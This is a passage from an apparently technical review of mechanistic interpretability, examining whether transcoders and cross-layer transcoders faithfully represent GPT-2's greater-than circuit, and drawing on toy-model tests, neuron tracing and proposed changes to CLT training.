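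"Validate" is too strong. The interventions were laborious, but Hanna and colleagues used them to establish that the parts they named affect GPT-2's answer. Goodfire also knew the earlier findings when it chose which features to show and how to interpret them. Dunefsky and colleagues warn that this can lead to confirmation bias. In other parts of their paper, they guarded against it by picking features at random and working out what activated them from the circuit alone, before reading any text on which the features were active. Goodfire took no similar precaution.

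Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give a more measured account in their joint report on Neuronpedia. They describe the features as various heuristics that contribute to the task. They consider promoting large numbers regardless of the start year better than chance but often wrong, and they call the parity feature "seemingly inappropriate". All seven people credited with the Goodfire post also co-wrote the joint report, so its assessment is not independent.

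The joint report also describes one feature too favorably. It says the feature is active only for start years close to 11, lowers numbers below 11 and raises larger ones. The nearest match in Goodfire's post is feature 461858, which lowers every year after about 1730. Draye and colleagues go further and cite the post as a replication of the greater-than mechanism, although the post contains no test of whether the features reproduce it when combined.

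## Tests on models whose mechanism was built in

Two of the features in Goodfire's post are very narrow. Feature 349410 is active for one start year and feature 461858 for nine. GPT-2 itself might divide the century into pieces this small, or the transcoder might cause the narrowness. In their joint report on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues think sparse training is the likely cause. They also describe two general limits of circuit tracing that are relevant to this question.

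One limitation is that an attribution graph covers a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. This limited which features Goodfire could find, but it doesn't explain why some of those features are narrow, because Goodfire measured their activations across the whole century.

The other limit is that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features for particular combinations of inputs. Sparse training could produce these lookup features because it favors having few features active at once, not few features overall. Locating a number on a helix takes several coordinates, all in use for every number, whereas with a hundred narrow features, one for each number,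 only one has to be active at a time.

Removing the curve of start years that Hanna and colleagues found made little difference, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 relies on any such structure for years. Tests on GPT-2 also cannot settle whether the narrow features are the model's own, because nobody knows its full mechanism. Tests on small models with a known mechanism can at least show what transcoders get wrong.

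### A transcoder that memorises

In the simplest of these tests, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons handle each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data one fixed list, p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, whose output is

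p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

where λ and b are constants. This feature recognises p and outputs p, although the original model does not treat p specially. It makes the transcoder sparser, because the original mechanism needs three active neurons for p and the new feature does the job alone. Such features formed only when the data contained repeats and the training rewarded sparsity.

If λ is 1 and b is 2, the feature gives the right output for p, since 3 − 2 = 1, but its output depends on the inputs in the wrong way. If the third number drops to 0.9, the original model outputs 1, 1 and 0.9, but the feature outputs 0.9 in all three places.

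The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. For the first three numbers at p, the original model's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorising feature's has 1s everywhere. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians. Full Jacobians take a lot of compute, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature but left the features for the first three numbers slightly distorted.

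Jacobian matching may not work as well elsewhere. A transcoder could lower the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Real MLPs also seem to spread one feature over several neurons, which blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and has low confidence in it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared Jacobians in a real model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Features that nearly duplicate a neuron accounted for almost all of that similarity, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. The blurring Olah describes could explain some of the mismatch, but the gap between the two groups of features is harder to explain that way.

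Feature 349410 stands for one start year, so it might be a product of memorisation. But a strange-looking feature can also come from the model itself. When Shabalin and Piotrowski examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the most important features closely matched neurons that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had already identified. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Comparing feature 349410 with GPT-2's neurons in a similar way would help to show whether it also comes from the model.

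### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah's model has only one layer. A CLT can go wrong in another way because its features also write to later layers. To test this, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer model by hand in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false and XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

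The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, both pairs differ, so the answer should be true. In the first layer, e and h are 1 and the other two neurons are 0. The second layer computes 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. If d changes to −1, h and the final output both fall to 0. The second-layer neuron depends entirely on the first layer's outputs, and the model fails without that connection.

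Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder found both steps. Its second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true. With enough features and enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer features was ever active.

The CLT learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four detect pairs that fail the XOR test and cancel the unwanted output. In the example above, only one feature is active, and it directly writes the outputs of both layers. An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the inputs causing the final answer in one step.

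A simplified version of the shortcut adds up four terms, one for each true combination. The term for the example is

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

It equals 1 for that input and 0 for the other fifteen. One layer is therefore enough to compute the right answers, so accurate outputs cannot show that a model computes them this way.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

The CLT training method of Ameisen and colleagues favours such shortcuts. Its sparsity penalty depends on each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. For N decoder vectors of length r, that length is r√N, so one feature with four vectors has a length of 2r, while four features with one vector each have a total length of 4r. Because the penalty levels off, extra decoder vectors add even less to it when a feature is already very active.

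Some CLTs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. TopK limits only the number of active features, so there is no penalty for extra decoder vectors. Goodfire largely followed Ameisen and colleagues' method, so its training presumably also favored a CLT that skips steps.

It is less certain how often this incentive affects what CLTs learn in language models. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only 16 inputs. A lookup table for ordinary text would be enormous, so a CLT with a limited number of features might do better by learning the real steps.

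A reader of an online version of the paper raised another objection, that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the idea but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two models might multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so testing their answers would not tell them apart.

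The reply is right about the definition, but the reader's test is still worth running, and it shows that the simplified shortcut above can give the wrong output. With a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original model has e = 2 and the other first-layer neurons at 0, so it outputs 1, while the four-term shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT could give some other number, since its weights differ from those of the simplified version. For the greater-than task, the price ranges from the 2023 study could serve as new inputs.

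### Signs of the shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma

Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-2 Small. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features across layers, even though their layers were also trained together. The imbalance therefore seems to come from the cross-layer design.

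Having fewer active features in later layers doesn't prove that the CLT skips steps, because merging repeated features into one early feature, as CLTs are meant to do, has the same effect.

They found a starker contrast in Gemma 2 2B, where they traced 60 prompts with existing transcoders. Nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top answer came from layers 0 and 1, while the contributions of the per-layer transcoders built up steadily over the layers. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

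One prompt came from the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders had late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no matching features in the CLT, whose graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

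The steering experiment is good evidence that these features affect Gemma's output on more than one memorised text, but weaker evidence that Gemma normally uses them as a separate step. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right here and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

Goodfire's features on the greater-than task do not start in layers 0 and 1. This doesn't count against the theory, because the start year reaches the last position only in the middle layers, and a CLT could still skip the steps after it arrives. None of Goodfire's nine features appear to be in layer 10, which would fit with such skipping, but nine hand-picked features are too few to show that it happened.

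### Recovering the units of a language model

Computing absolute values and Boolean logic is very different from modeling text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small five-layer language model and trained it on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule allows only eight to be active at a time. Although the researchers did not choose what each neuron would do, they know exactly which neurons are active and what vector each one writes, so they can check whether another method recovers those vectors.

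Korznikov and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder on the MLP in layer 2, to predict the MLP's output from its input. For comparison, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the output from the output itself. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at once, like the MLP. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar feature vector, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

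The transcoder still scored higher when Korznikov and colleagues changed the sparsity rule or the number of active features. With four active features instead of eight, it scored 0.661 against 0.378. Learning the computation therefore seems to recover a model's units better than learning only its outputs.

A score of 0.709 is well short of full recovery, even though the transcoder had the right number of features and the right sparsity. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder's error in predicting the MLP's output was only about 1%, so even a very accurate transcoder can have units that differ noticeably from the model's.

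GPT-2 should be harder, because its MLPs have no such limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense copy was associated mainly with about 150 of the original neurons. Training a transcoder on this copy and looking for the original neurons would be closer to Goodfire's test of its CLT.

The experiment compares units in one layer, so it can't show whether a CLT would skip steps between layers. Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits from the model for 15 further prompts by removing neurons and measuring the effect. With at most 50 neurons each, 14 of these circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction. They could serve as reference circuits for testing whether a CLT trained on the same model skips steps.

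### Tracing neurons directly

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also avoid unfaithful transcoders, by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. They freeze the nonlinear parts, as in a local replacement model, and estimate each neuron's contribution to the answer with a single backward pass. Their method has no error nodes because it doesn't replace the MLPs.

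Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb that follows has to agree with "secretaries". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when every other MLP neuron was held at its average activation. In earlier comparisons, neurons had looked much worse than sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by using neuron activations instead of the MLP's combined output, and by improving the estimates of each neuron's contribution.

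They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found similar intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT, so a CLT does not always miss them.

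Neurons have their own drawbacks. A circuit of hundreds of neurons is hard to read, and the clean account of the Dallas question depends on manual selection. Each graph still covers only one prompt. For the greater-than task, though, neuron tracing would allow a direct comparison with the 2023 heatmaps, without matching two different kinds of unit.

### Changing how CLTs learn

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLT training. They think the most promising is a separate penalty on each decoder vector, which would make the total penalty for N equal vectors about N times the penalty for one, instead of √N times. They had not tested this change. One reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

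Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range. In GPT-2, a range of five layers would let a feature in layer 8 write to every later layer.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, changed how a CLT divides its active features among layers. Their CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all layers, instead of ten in each layer. This reduced the unexplained variance in the MLP outputs from 27.64% to 27.07% and raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617.

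Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Layer 3 received 13.8, although its output is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues link this to an effect Lange and colleagues describe, in which extra decoder vectors add little to the sparsity penalty.

Zhuo and colleagues' method may even strengthen the incentive to skip steps. It ranks features by activation multiplied by the joint length of their decoder vectors, so a feature scores higher if it writes to more layers. They measured reconstruction and replacement scores, neither of which would reveal skipped steps. The CLT in the Boolean model reconstructed every output perfectly, so it would have no error nodes and a perfect replacement score, even though it missed the second step.
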